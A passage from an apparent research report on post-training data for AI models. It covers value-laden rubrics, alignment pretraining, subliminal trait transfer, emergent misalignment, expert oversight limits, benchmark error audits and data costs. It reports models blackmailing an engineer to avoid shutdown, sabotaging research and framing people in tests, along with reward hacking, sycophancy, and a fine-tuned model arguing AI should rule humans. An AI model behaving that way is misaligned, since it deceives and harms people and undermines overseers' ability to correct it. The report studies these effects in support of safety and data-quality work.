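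The wording therefore matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model turn admirable values, such as empathy and social harmony, into grading rubrics. Some rubrics gave credit for validating users or for softening corrections they needed. After 1,000 steps of RL, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on rubrics that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than one trained on rubrics that played them down. The effect is small, and the researchers had searched for values likely to cause it. Values chosen at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

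### Teaching values with documents and reasons

Grading works only on situations that come up in training, and developers can't anticipate everything. Some therefore train models on synthetic documents about how an AI should behave, hoping the lesson will carry over to new situations. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea from the start of training, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining text reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, and adding more about misbehaving AI increased it. Post-training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. What people have written about AI on the web could presumably affect models in the same way.

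Anthropic has used related methods on its own products. In 2025, its researchers found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared ways of preventing this, using the average result of three tests that tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

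| Extra training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of a model resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the data with reasons | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

The last set was the most efficient, with only 3 million tokens compared with about 85 million in the set above it. It also looked much less like the tests, which makes it more likely that the model learned something general rather than how to pass them. For each example, Claude drafted an answer and then rewrote it while consulting the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without the rewriting step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, so the quality of individual answers mattered a lot.

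Experts could have written a set this small. At the thousand tokens an hour assumed earlier, 3 million tokens would take 3,000 hours and cost $285,000 at Mercor's average rate. Kutasov and colleagues didn't try this, so we can't know from their experiment whether ethicists or experienced advisers would have done better than Claude.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later RL, although the RL tasks were chosen to encourage harmless behaviour too. Kutasov and colleagues say that these methods would not stop a model from learning to reward hack if its other tasks encouraged it.

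Later training that conflicts with the documents can largely undo their effect. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained it on 190 million tokens of text, half about the job and half ordinary filler, which taught it to follow a charter of rules even when breaking them was cheaper. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest choice also followed the charter. In later tests where the cheapest choice broke the charter, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%.

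In conversation, the two versions of the model seemed the same. Both could recite the charter, and both said they preferred rules to profit. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change. (A practical test, such as offering it a profitable way to break a rule, would have caught it.)

The documents also didn't reliably teach rules that the later examples left out. Compliance with those rules rose from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another, even though both had fully learned the demonstrated rules. Baines and colleagues used invented tasks and a simplified training process, and frontier companies may have better methods. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), synthetic documents made a model view reward hacking more favourably but didn't stop it from becoming misaligned more broadly when it learned to hack.

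These results don't contradict Anthropic's. Documents seem to work well when later training supports them or doesn't cover the subject, and poorly when it rewards something else, so even a carefully written constitution can't make up for badly built RL tasks.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training on a model's output can also pass on traits that nobody intended to teach. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A developer tells a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and has it continue lists of random numbers. The developer then removes anything that isn't a properly formatted number and trains a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" much more often than before. *Reproducing and Evaluating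 the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) adds a control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction, to test whether the teacher's preference caused the change.

The original experiments largely required the teacher and student to start from the same model. A simplified calculation explains why. Suppose both start with the same parameters, and the teacher's then change by a small amount $\Delta$. Its output on any prompt changes by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, to imitate this output, its parameters change by about $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. We can measure how far this goes in the teacher's direction by multiplying the two changes:

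$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The result is never negative, so imitation never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student that starts from a different model, because its $J$ is different. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version, but the proof covers only one tiny step and doesn't show whether a particular trait will become strong enough to notice.

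More recent experiments have weakened, but not removed, the condition that the two models share starting parameters. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a model from the Qwen family was trained on a million lists written by a copy of itself that had a preference for cats, and it then named cats in 57–80% of its answers. A Llama model trained on the same lists named cats in only a few percent of its answers, up from none before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between small models that shared neither their starting parameters nor the order of their training data, and between models of different sizes.

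Skills can also pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count letters in words answered unrelated instructions, and a student with the same starting model was trained on those answers. In the best version, the student's accuracy at counting letters rose by 32.5 points, to 59.8%. A student from a different model family did not improve.

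Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also mostly vanished if the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. They conclude that this is an unreliable way for a trait to spread.

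Still, developers sometimes meet the condition of shared origin exactly. When they train several specialists from one base model and distil them into a single successor, as Lambert describes, every teacher and the student start from the same parameters. The trait can also persist across generations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed chains of students, each trained on the output of the one before, and found that if the first student picked up the trait, it faded only slowly in its successors. This persistence differs from model collapse, in which repeated training loses rare information.

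Reading through the data to check it doesn't help much. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) and *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) both warn that filtering examples by their meaning may not stop unwanted traits. A tax lawyer could approve every memo without learning anything about the other habits of the model that wrote them. It would be more useful to record which model wrote each item, choose a generator from a different model family than the student's, and test the trained student for the generator's known traits.

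### Narrow faults with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on bad data about one subject can make it behave badly on others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure programs without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, in some cases arguing that AI should rule over people. The same kind of code had no such effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model seems to have learned from what the answers implied about the assistant's intentions as well as from the code.

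*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises later work in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations had similar effects on models from three families. However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varies from one question to another, so a short test can easily miss it.

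Bad advice like this could come from a model or from a careless or dishonest contractor. The original experiments used training sets made up almost entirely of harmful answers, unlike a collection of tax memos with a few honest mistakes, so they are not evidence that ordinary errors make models malicious. But a supplier who systematically hides problems from the user could do more damage than you would expect from the number of bad tax answers.

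Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Screening catches a lot of obviously harmful material, but developers therefore also need to test the trained model, even if nothing in the data looks wrong.

### Removing dangerous material

Screening can also keep a model from learning some kinds of dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests, and still resisted learning the missing material after 300 million tokens of further training on it. But they could use such information if it was in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection when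 a model can search the web.

Filtering out a dangerous skill removes more useful ability when the two are closely related. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The lost skills included some that help defenders find weaknesses in their own systems. The model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33%, because improvements elsewhere in training had added much more than the filter removed.

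Experts can't filter a whole corpus by hand, but they can define what is dangerous and help distinguish, for example, a guide to defending a network from a guide to attacking one. A filter that makes this distinction badly might remove a useful subject from the training data, or leave in most of what it was supposed to remove.

### How much experts can oversee

Ratings, rules and rewards are substitutes for what people want. A good reason to keep experts involved is that someone has to notice when these substitutes stop working. With the GPT-4o update, expert testers noticed a problem that the automatic tests and the users in the trial had missed. These testers were experienced model designers rather than professionals in a particular subject. OpenAI overruled their judgement partly because it was vague.

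People can't notice mistakes that they don't understand. Sharma and colleagues measured how much a better judge could help. A model wrote 4,096 flattering answers to each misconception, and a judge picked the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers picked by Claude 2's reward model were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those picked by a judge that always preferred the truth. Experts would presumably come closer to that ideal judge in their own fields, but fewer people will be able to as models improve.

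Evaluators can miss errors because they lack skill or because they lack time. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people had three minutes to judge an answer about a story of about 5,000 tokens. Other people with no time limit supplied the correct answers to the same questions, so the task was within human ability. Frontier developers face both problems. A tax lawyer who misses an error after ten minutes might find it in four hours, but might never find an error in a proof that only a few mathematicians can follow.

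Tools can help with both, up to a point. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, search engines, AI assistants and a strict procedure made human checking much more valuable. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for opposite answers to a question about a story that the human judge couldn't read. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. This is encouraging, but the debaters could quote the story, software verified the quotations, and the judges lacked information rather than ability. Debate might work nearly as well for a tax memo, where the lawyer can look up a quoted section of the tax code. It would probably help less with a question of commercial judgement that no document can settle.

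In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tried a simpler form of help, a model that points out possible faults in code for a person to check. People working with this critic wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did by itself. A danger with all such tools is that the assistant may make the same mistakes as the model it reviews.

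*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a newer method, which labels each training example with how strict its evaluator is. After training, the developer supplies the label for a very strict evaluator, hoping the model will behave as if that evaluator would catch any fault. In one experiment, this reduced wrongful agreement with users from 47.9% to 21.6% on average. The method failed in three of nine runs, so developers can't yet rely on it.

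The two arguments therefore apply to different parts of the job. Experts are well placed to say what a good memo is for, notice when training has begun to reward something else, and check a small sample slowly with good tools. But they are poorly suited to approving thousands of answers quickly or certifying work that nobody in their profession fully understands. For that work, a developer needs an independent check, such as a proof checker or an experiment, or has to accept that the training signal may be wrong.

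### Whose values the data carries

Each source of data also brings in somebody's values. Crowd ratings favour what the hired workers like, and thumbs-up ratings favour what pleases users in the moment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative annotators and checking how often each dataset rewards agreement with false claims.

Experts' jobs can bias the data they produce. A tax lawyer in private practice may give the highest rating to a memo that finds every legal way to reduce a company's tax bill, while a lawyer at the tax authority may prefer a more cautious one, even though both know the law. A developer who recruits only from law firms will train the model to favor the client's interests, probably without anyone having decided to do so.

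Written principles spread their writers' choices much further, because models apply them to millions of examples. Synthetic documents can do the same for almost any cause. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes 2,500 documents, generated with a Gemini model, that link being a good assistant with compassion for animals. The documents consistently describe projects as more efficient and innovative when they consider animal welfare, but never tell the model to care about animals. Documents that appealed to trusted institutions were especially effective. Many people would share this aim, but someone with a different aim could use the same template.

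The experiments on flattery and subliminal learning suggest that a generator's own habits add another set of values, which perhaps nobody chose. Outsiders can at least read and dispute a published constitution. The values in a set of ratings are much harder to see without a statistical analysis like the one by Sharma and colleagues.

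## Audits of errors in expert and synthetic data

Data that experts wrote and other experts approved often contains serious errors. Estimates range from about 8% of questions in one well-known set to 42% in another. Coding tasks that software collected from public repositories are no cleaner, with about 30% broken in one set. Careful checking seems to matter at least as much as who made the items, and for difficult work it can be most of the cost.

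All of these sets are used to test models, so they are an imperfect guide to errors in private training data. Outsiders examine a well-known test for years, while perhaps only the seller and the buyer ever look at a private training set. But a buyer who pays $2,000 for a task may check it more carefully than a volunteer would.

### Questions written by experts

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, mostly academics, who competed for a $500,000 prize pool. A question could go forward only if leading models failed it. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), about 13,000 questions passed this test, and expert review narrowed them to 6,000 candidates. The organisers published 2,500 and kept others private, so they accepted at least 19% of the questions that the models had failed.

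The reviewer instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) put the average review time at three to five minutes per question. Reviewers didn't have to work out the answer if they lacked the knowledge or if doing so would take more than five minutes. An hour of expert time for each published question would have cost about $240,000 at Mercor's average rate, or roughly half the prize pool.

FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, later used a literature-search agent and independent experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half, while the rest depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Only five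 atoms of oganesson have ever been made, and chemists expect it to be a solid.

The HLE team then did its own check of biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count. The error rate therefore depends partly on how an auditor treats disagreement.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole set for Alibaba. Outside experts judged each question and answer, models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. The team passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and couldn't settle the other 689. A revision might only repair the notation or the explanation, so the share of wrong answers could be lower than the 73% of questions that didn't pass unchanged. After the revisions, models scored 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording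 or answer had been wrong, and 7 to 10 points higher overall. If nearly all of the overall gain came from those questions, they made up between a sixth and a third of the set, which fits the narrower audits.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath contains mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and that typically take a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked them, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) listed 135 of 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed.

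GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had a stricter check from the start, in which other experts tried to answer each question. Its Diamond subset includes only questions that two of these experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly and the other missed because of a clear mistake. Even so, the benchmark tracker labindex reports that Epoch AI estimates about 8% of the 198 Diamond questions may be invalid.

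### Why difficult sets collect errors

HLE's rule of keeping only questions that models fail also selects for wrong answers. A model that solves a question correctly will "fail" it if the official answer is wrong. Suppose a share $e$ of submitted questions have wrong official answers, which the model never happens to match, and the model solves a share $s$ of the sound ones. Among the questions it fails, the share with wrong answers is

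$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-s)}$$

If 5% of submitted questions are wrong and the model can't solve any of the sound ones, 5% of the questions it fails are wrong. That share rises to 21% if the model solves 80% of the sound questions, and to 51% if it solves 95%. A dataset that looked clean when models were weak can therefore become a poor source of difficult questions as models improve, even if nobody changes it. A developer who buys RL tasks because the current model rarely solves them risks getting a high share of flawed tasks for the same reason.

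SWE-bench Verified takes its coding tasks from past corrections in public repositories, so experts screened them but didn't write them. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and 500 went into the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team verified any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. The figure for the full set could be higher, because the audit didn't cover the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

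Most of the flawed tests were too strict. One required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so correct programs that gave the function another name failed. In training, a test like this would penalize correct solutions. A test that checks too little would reward incorrect ones, which makes possible the grader exploits described earlier.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, confirmed 200 of these as broken. Five engineers per task, working separately from the agents, confirmed 249. The engineers were especially likely to notice tests that checked too little, naming this as the main problem in 9.4% of the whole set, compared with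 4.1% for the agents. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

The first of these audits also found leaked answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the official fix, or exact details of the task, for some items in SWE-bench Verified. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly. Publishing a set of expert-written questions creates the same risk, because models trained on web data may learn the answers.

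### Raters, labellers and their chatbots

People who judge answers make systematic mistakes too. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared people's overall ratings of model answers with their reports of specific faults, and found that the overall ratings gave too little weight to factual errors. People also noticed fewer factual errors when the researchers had models write in a more assertive tone than when they had them write in a less assertive one. Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because the extra raters would tend to make the same mistakes.

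Some of the data collected from human workers is written by language models. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid crowd workers to summarise research abstracts, recorded their keystrokes and ran the results through a detector of machine-written text. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up experiment, the figure was around 30%, and asking workers not to use models and making it harder to copy and paste cut it by about half. These figures are for crowd workers in 2023. The evidence on experts is mostly individual accounts, like that of the retail specialist who used Copilot and ChatGPT to write tasks.

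Working conditions probably contribute to errors. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is based on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, whose median wage was $15 an hour. Of these, 87% said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been properly trained for. More than half of those who had an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the work accurately. A union helped run the survey, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer it, so the percentages may not apply to all data workers.

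*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compares experts, students, crowd workers and a model, each labelling 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. The easier task is to label whether a sentence is positive or negative about aspects such as the food or service. The harder task also requires marking the exact words that name the thing being judged. The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on 924 sentences labelled by two experts. The table gives agreement within each group and the scores of one trained model, Llama 3.1 8B, all out of 100.

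| Labeller | Agreement, easier | Agreement, harder | Trained model, easier | Trained model, harder | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 79 | 32 | 85.6 | 65.5 | £0.41 for three people |
| Students | 63 | 51 | 85.7 | 69.3 | Course credits |
| Gemma 3 27B, five runs | 97 | 90 | 84.9 | 66.2 | About $0.0025 |
| Expert | One person | One person | 86.4 | 71.5 | Not reported |

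The source hardly mattered for the easier labels, and the model cost a tiny fraction as much as the crowd. Expert labels were clearly better for the harder ones in this comparison. With two older methods, expert labels beat the crowd's by an even wider margin, though a model that saw only 50 examples in its prompt did best with Gemma's labels. The model's labels were far more consistent across runs than people's labels were with each other, because repeated runs share the same mistakes. A model trained on its labels did worse than one trained on the students' labels.

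The reported advantage for experts may be overstated. The "expert" was a single PhD student who revised existing labels and changed or removed only about 7% of them. Two experienced annotators from the same research project labelled the test sentences, so the expert probably had labelling habits similar to theirs.

### What goes wrong in generated data

Wrong answers are common in generated data, even from strong models. Only about half of the answers in s1's carefully selected training set were correct. With weaker generators, the error rate depends on the subject. In *Know When To Fold 'Em*, Chowdhury, Zawad and Yan (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model write 1,000 solutions for each of seven collections of mathematics and chemistry questions. Between 20% and 43% of the solutions for each collection failed the final checks.

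Repetition and a narrow style are harder to find because each item may look fine by itself. For example, Banerjee and colleagues' generator kept reusing phrases across different personas, which a reviewer would notice only by reading many conversations together. Such a dataset can get a perfect score in an audit that checks items one at a time.

An audit can miss faults it wasn't designed to find. Two annotators checked each of 150 items from *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, and 149 passed. But the annotators only checked whether the texts followed the intended design, and assumed that the underlying facts were correct. Even for the faults they looked for, one failure in 150 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%.

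Chowdhury and colleagues reduce waste by stopping bad items early. Simple rules check the question before the model starts on a solution, then check the solution when it is half finished and again when it is complete. Only items that pass go to an LLM judge and a human check. In one example, the model calculated $3\times60$ instead of $4\times60$, and the rules stopped it after 254 tokens. The full solution would have taken 875.

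This saved between 11% and 77% of tokens, depending on the model and the questions. The rules wrongly rejected 3.2% of good solutions and missed 8.7% of bad ones. The 77% figure comes from a set of school mathematics problems on which only 26% of solutions were bad in the separate error test. Stopping every bad solution immediately would save about 26% of tokens if good and bad solutions were equally long, so much of the 77% probably reflects an unusually wordy baseline. The method also depends on errors that a rule can recognise, which include arithmetic slips but usually not the omission of a relevant exemption from a tax memo.

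### A procedure for checking a dataset

Suppose a developer wants 1,000 tax memos written by lawyers, a model or both. Checking starts before anyone writes a memo, with guidelines that define an acceptable one and settle predictable disputes, such as whether a memo may assume facts the client hasn't given. A few lawyers then try the guidelines on a small batch and revise them wherever the lawyers disagree. Donhauser and colleagues did this for their test sentences, and agreement on the harder labels rose from 63 in the first batch to 77 in the last. Asking writers for a full solution can also expose errors. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that several mathematicians found mistakes in their own questions while writing out the solutions.

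A developer can check whether reviewers are paying attention by mixing memos with known verdicts into their work. With 20 hidden memos and a pass mark of 16, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance of passing, and one who is right 60% of the time has a 5% chance. This is cheap for short judgements. But if each review takes a lawyer four hours, 20 hidden memos cost $7,600 per reviewer at Mercor's average rate, so the developer might plant one or two errors in ordinary memos instead.

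Double annotation means that two people judge the same item without seeing each other's verdict. The raw rate of agreement can be misleading, because two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each person uses each verdict. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

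Suppose two lawyers review 100 memos. Both accept 70, both reject 10, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 80 memos, so $p_o=0.80$. Each accepts 80% of memos, so by chance they would both accept $0.8\times0.8=64\%$ and both reject $0.2\times0.2=4\%$, which makes $p_e=0.68$. Kappa is then

$$\kappa=\frac{0.80-0.68}{1-0.68}=0.375$$

If the lawyers had each accepted only half the memos and still agreed on 80, $p_e$ would be 0.50 and kappa 0.60. The 93.9% agreement on PRBench's criteria is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the reviewers would approve a bad criterion. Even a high kappa doesn't prove that the verdicts are right, since two lawyers may share a misunderstanding.

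When the two disagree, an adjudicator, usually a more senior expert, reads both explanations and decides. Some items have no clear answer and should be removed. Zhai and colleagues labelled 689 questions as uncertain rather than forcing a verdict.

Blind re-solving is a stricter check than review. For a legal task, a second lawyer gets only the request and the files, writes a memo from scratch, and compares it with the official one. When experts redid some APEX-Agents tasks this way, they found faults that earlier reviews had missed. A different answer doesn't prove the official one is wrong, so each mismatch has to be adjudicated. On the full GPQA set, experts in the relevant field matched the official answer only 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting their clear mistakes.

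Models can do a first round of re-solving cheaply. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one of its models had answered correctly, and found wrong official answers to two of the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school statistics exam. This method misses mistakes that the models share with the exam writer. Statistical methods can supplement it by flagging questions with an odd pattern of right and wrong answers across many models. The Stanford AI Lab found that different statistical methods caught different invalid questions, so combining several makes sense.

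The next step is to remove duplicates. Software can find exact copies by comparing a short code calculated from each text. To find near-copies, it can split each memo into overlapping five-word sequences and divide the number of sequences two memos share by the number that occur in either. If each has 100 different sequences and they share 80, the result is $80/120=0.67$, and a developer might remove one of the pair. The same comparison with public tests finds leaked questions but usually misses paraphrased or translated ones.

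The last check is to train small models with and without the new memos, then compare them on tax work that was not in their training data. This trial can reveal problems that no reviewer thought to look for, but only if they have a large effect. If each model answers about half of 500 test questions correctly, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so the trial could not reliably detect a real improvement of 1 point.

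### The cost of a usable item

The cost of checking changes which data is cheaper. The numbers below are illustrative, not market prices. Suppose a model writes a task for $0.05, an expert charges $20 to check it, and 10% of the tasks are usable. An expert charges $150 to write and check a similar task, and 80% of these expert-written tasks are usable. In a third option, an automatic filter first discards most of the bad generated tasks, so half of those the expert checks are usable.

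If $g$ is the cost of generating a task, $s$ the share that passes the filter, $k$ the cost of the expert's check and $y$ the share of checked tasks that are usable, each usable generated task costs

$$C=\frac{g/s+k}{y}$$

| Method | Cost per checked task | Usable share | Cost per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate, then expert check | $20.05 | 10% | $200.50 |
| Expert writing | $150.00 | 80% | $187.50 |
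| Generate, filter, then expert check | $20.50 | 50% | $41.00 |

The third row assumes that the filter passes only a tenth of the generated tasks and discards half of the good ones. Losing those good tasks hardly matters because replacing them costs little. A perfect filter for good tasks would reduce the price only to $40.50. Stopping bad generations early saves even less here, at most about $1 per usable task, but it could matter a lot for a developer who generates millions of items without human review.

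Checking accounts for $40 of the $41 and generation for only $1, so the cost of the data depends mostly on the cost of checking. If a proper check takes four hours of blind re-solving at $95 an hour, a usable generated task costs about $761, even with the filter. If writing a task also takes an expert four hours, an expert-written task costs $950. The generated task is then only a fifth cheaper, down from more than three quarters.

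The filter can also improve the accepted data. Suppose the expert accepts every good task and 5% of the bad ones. Without the filter, 10% of the tasks that reach the expert are good, so 31% of the accepted tasks are bad, by the same arithmetic as for the memo verifier. With the filter, about 5% of the accepted tasks are bad. This works only if the expert can still catch the errors that get past the filter. If the filter and the expert both accept any memo that reads well and cites the right section of the tax code, the developer will pay $41 for some memos that are wrong.

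## What developers disclose and what they spend

Developers who describe their post-training data say that models generated most of it. Yet sales of expert work have grown quickly, and people disagree about why. Expert work may be a small but essential part of the budget, or developers may be paying a lot for a modest gain.

### What developers say they train on

In its 2024 report on Nemotron-4 340B, NVIDIA said that models had generated more than 98% of the data for supervised fine-tuning and preference training. People annotated only about 20,000 items. Annotating them would have cost $26,000 at the crowd price of $1.30 each, or about $475,000 if an expert at Mercor's average rate had spent 15 minutes on each. Half of the human items trained the reward model, which then scored the generated answers, so those labels affected far more of the training data than the roughly 10,000 items themselves.

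Meta relied more on people for Llama 3, released the same year. Over six rounds of training, annotators compared answers from different models and sometimes edited the better one. For SFT, the model usually wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best. Meta also generated more than 2.7 million coding examples. As the theory of verifiers would predict, training the largest Llama 3 model on its own answers didn't help at first and sometimes made it worse, so Meta had the model run its code and correct the errors.

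Chinese developers' reports from 2025 describe even more automatic generation. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on about 85,000 agent tasks, including the 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, and models wrote most of the others. Moonshot built practice tasks for Kimi K2 around more than 3,000 real software tools and 20,000 invented ones, and a model judged the attempts against rubrics. Alibaba used people more selectively for Qwen3, to check answers to problems that a strong model consistently got wrong, where automatic labels are least reliable.

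| Model | Pretraining text | Examples and preference data | RL tasks | What the developer withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 9 trillion tokens, mostly written by people | Over 98% generated | None, only preference training | Cost of the human labels |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15.6 trillion tokens, mostly written by people | People compared answers; models wrote most SFT answers | None, only preference training | Number of human labels |
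| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Builds on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens | Specialist models wrote examples | About 85,000 agent tasks, mostly generated | Synthetic share of pretraining; human hours |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion tokens, some of them rewritten | Models wrote answers; models or people filtered them | Programs check some; a model applies rubrics to others | Synthetic share; number of human labels |
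| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion tokens, including trillions of synthetic ones | Models wrote the reasoning; people checked hard cases | 3,995 for one reasoning stage | Exact synthetic share; human hours |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 5.9 trillion tokens | Models wrote nearly all of the reasoning and answers | 104,869 prompts, about 7% from expert-written examinations | Little, since the data are public |
| Claude 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Types of source only | Types of source only | No counts | Proportions at every stage |

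The three companies in the last row disclose much less. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 lists public web pages, private data from other companies, data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who agreed to share it, and data generated inside Anthropic. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 mentions public information, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro mentions data from its own workforce and synthetic data. None of the cards gives amounts, so readers can't tell what share of the post-training data came from contractors.

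The developers who publish their training data mixes may not be representative. Most of them release their models' weights, and several have less money than OpenAI or Google and can train their models on answers from stronger ones. The companies that disclose the least are known to be big customers of expert-data firms. Published figures could therefore understate experts' importance at the frontier.

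### What Mercor's figures mean

Sales by data companies help fill this gap, though the figures are easy to misread. In late 2025, Mercor raised $350 million at a valuation of $10 billion. Data Phoenix reported that Mercor was paying more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $1.5 million a day. It put their average pay at $85 an hour, slightly below the $95 in the earlier examples.

By July 2026, Mercor's annual revenue rate had passed $2 billion, double what it was four months earlier. This is the total that customers pay, according to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*. Contractors get 60–70% of it, or $1.2–1.4 billion, and Mercor keeps $600–800 million. At $95 an hour, the contractors' share would pay for 13–15 million hours of work a year, about half the total in the earlier example of 30,000 experts working 20 hours a week.

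Mercor grew this fast even though Meta, one of its big customers, paused all work with it after a data breach in March. But other developers had reportedly stopped working with Scale AI after Meta invested about $14 billion in it, and some of that business probably went to Mercor, so Mercor's growth doesn't show how fast the whole market grew.

Some of the money comes from customers other than frontier developers. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, announced in November in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. He writes that large technology companies, developers of open models and ordinary businesses now use its services too. Some of these customers want to adapt an open model to their own work. Mercor also hopes to sell to Chinese developers and plans to open an office in Asia, according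 to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

Foody says Mercor's network has more than five million experts and that they are paid to train models. Divided among five million people, the contractors' total pay at its mid-2026 rate would average $240 to $280 each per year. Most of them must therefore do little or no paid work, so the figure is a better measure of how many people have signed up than of how much expert data Mercor can deliver.

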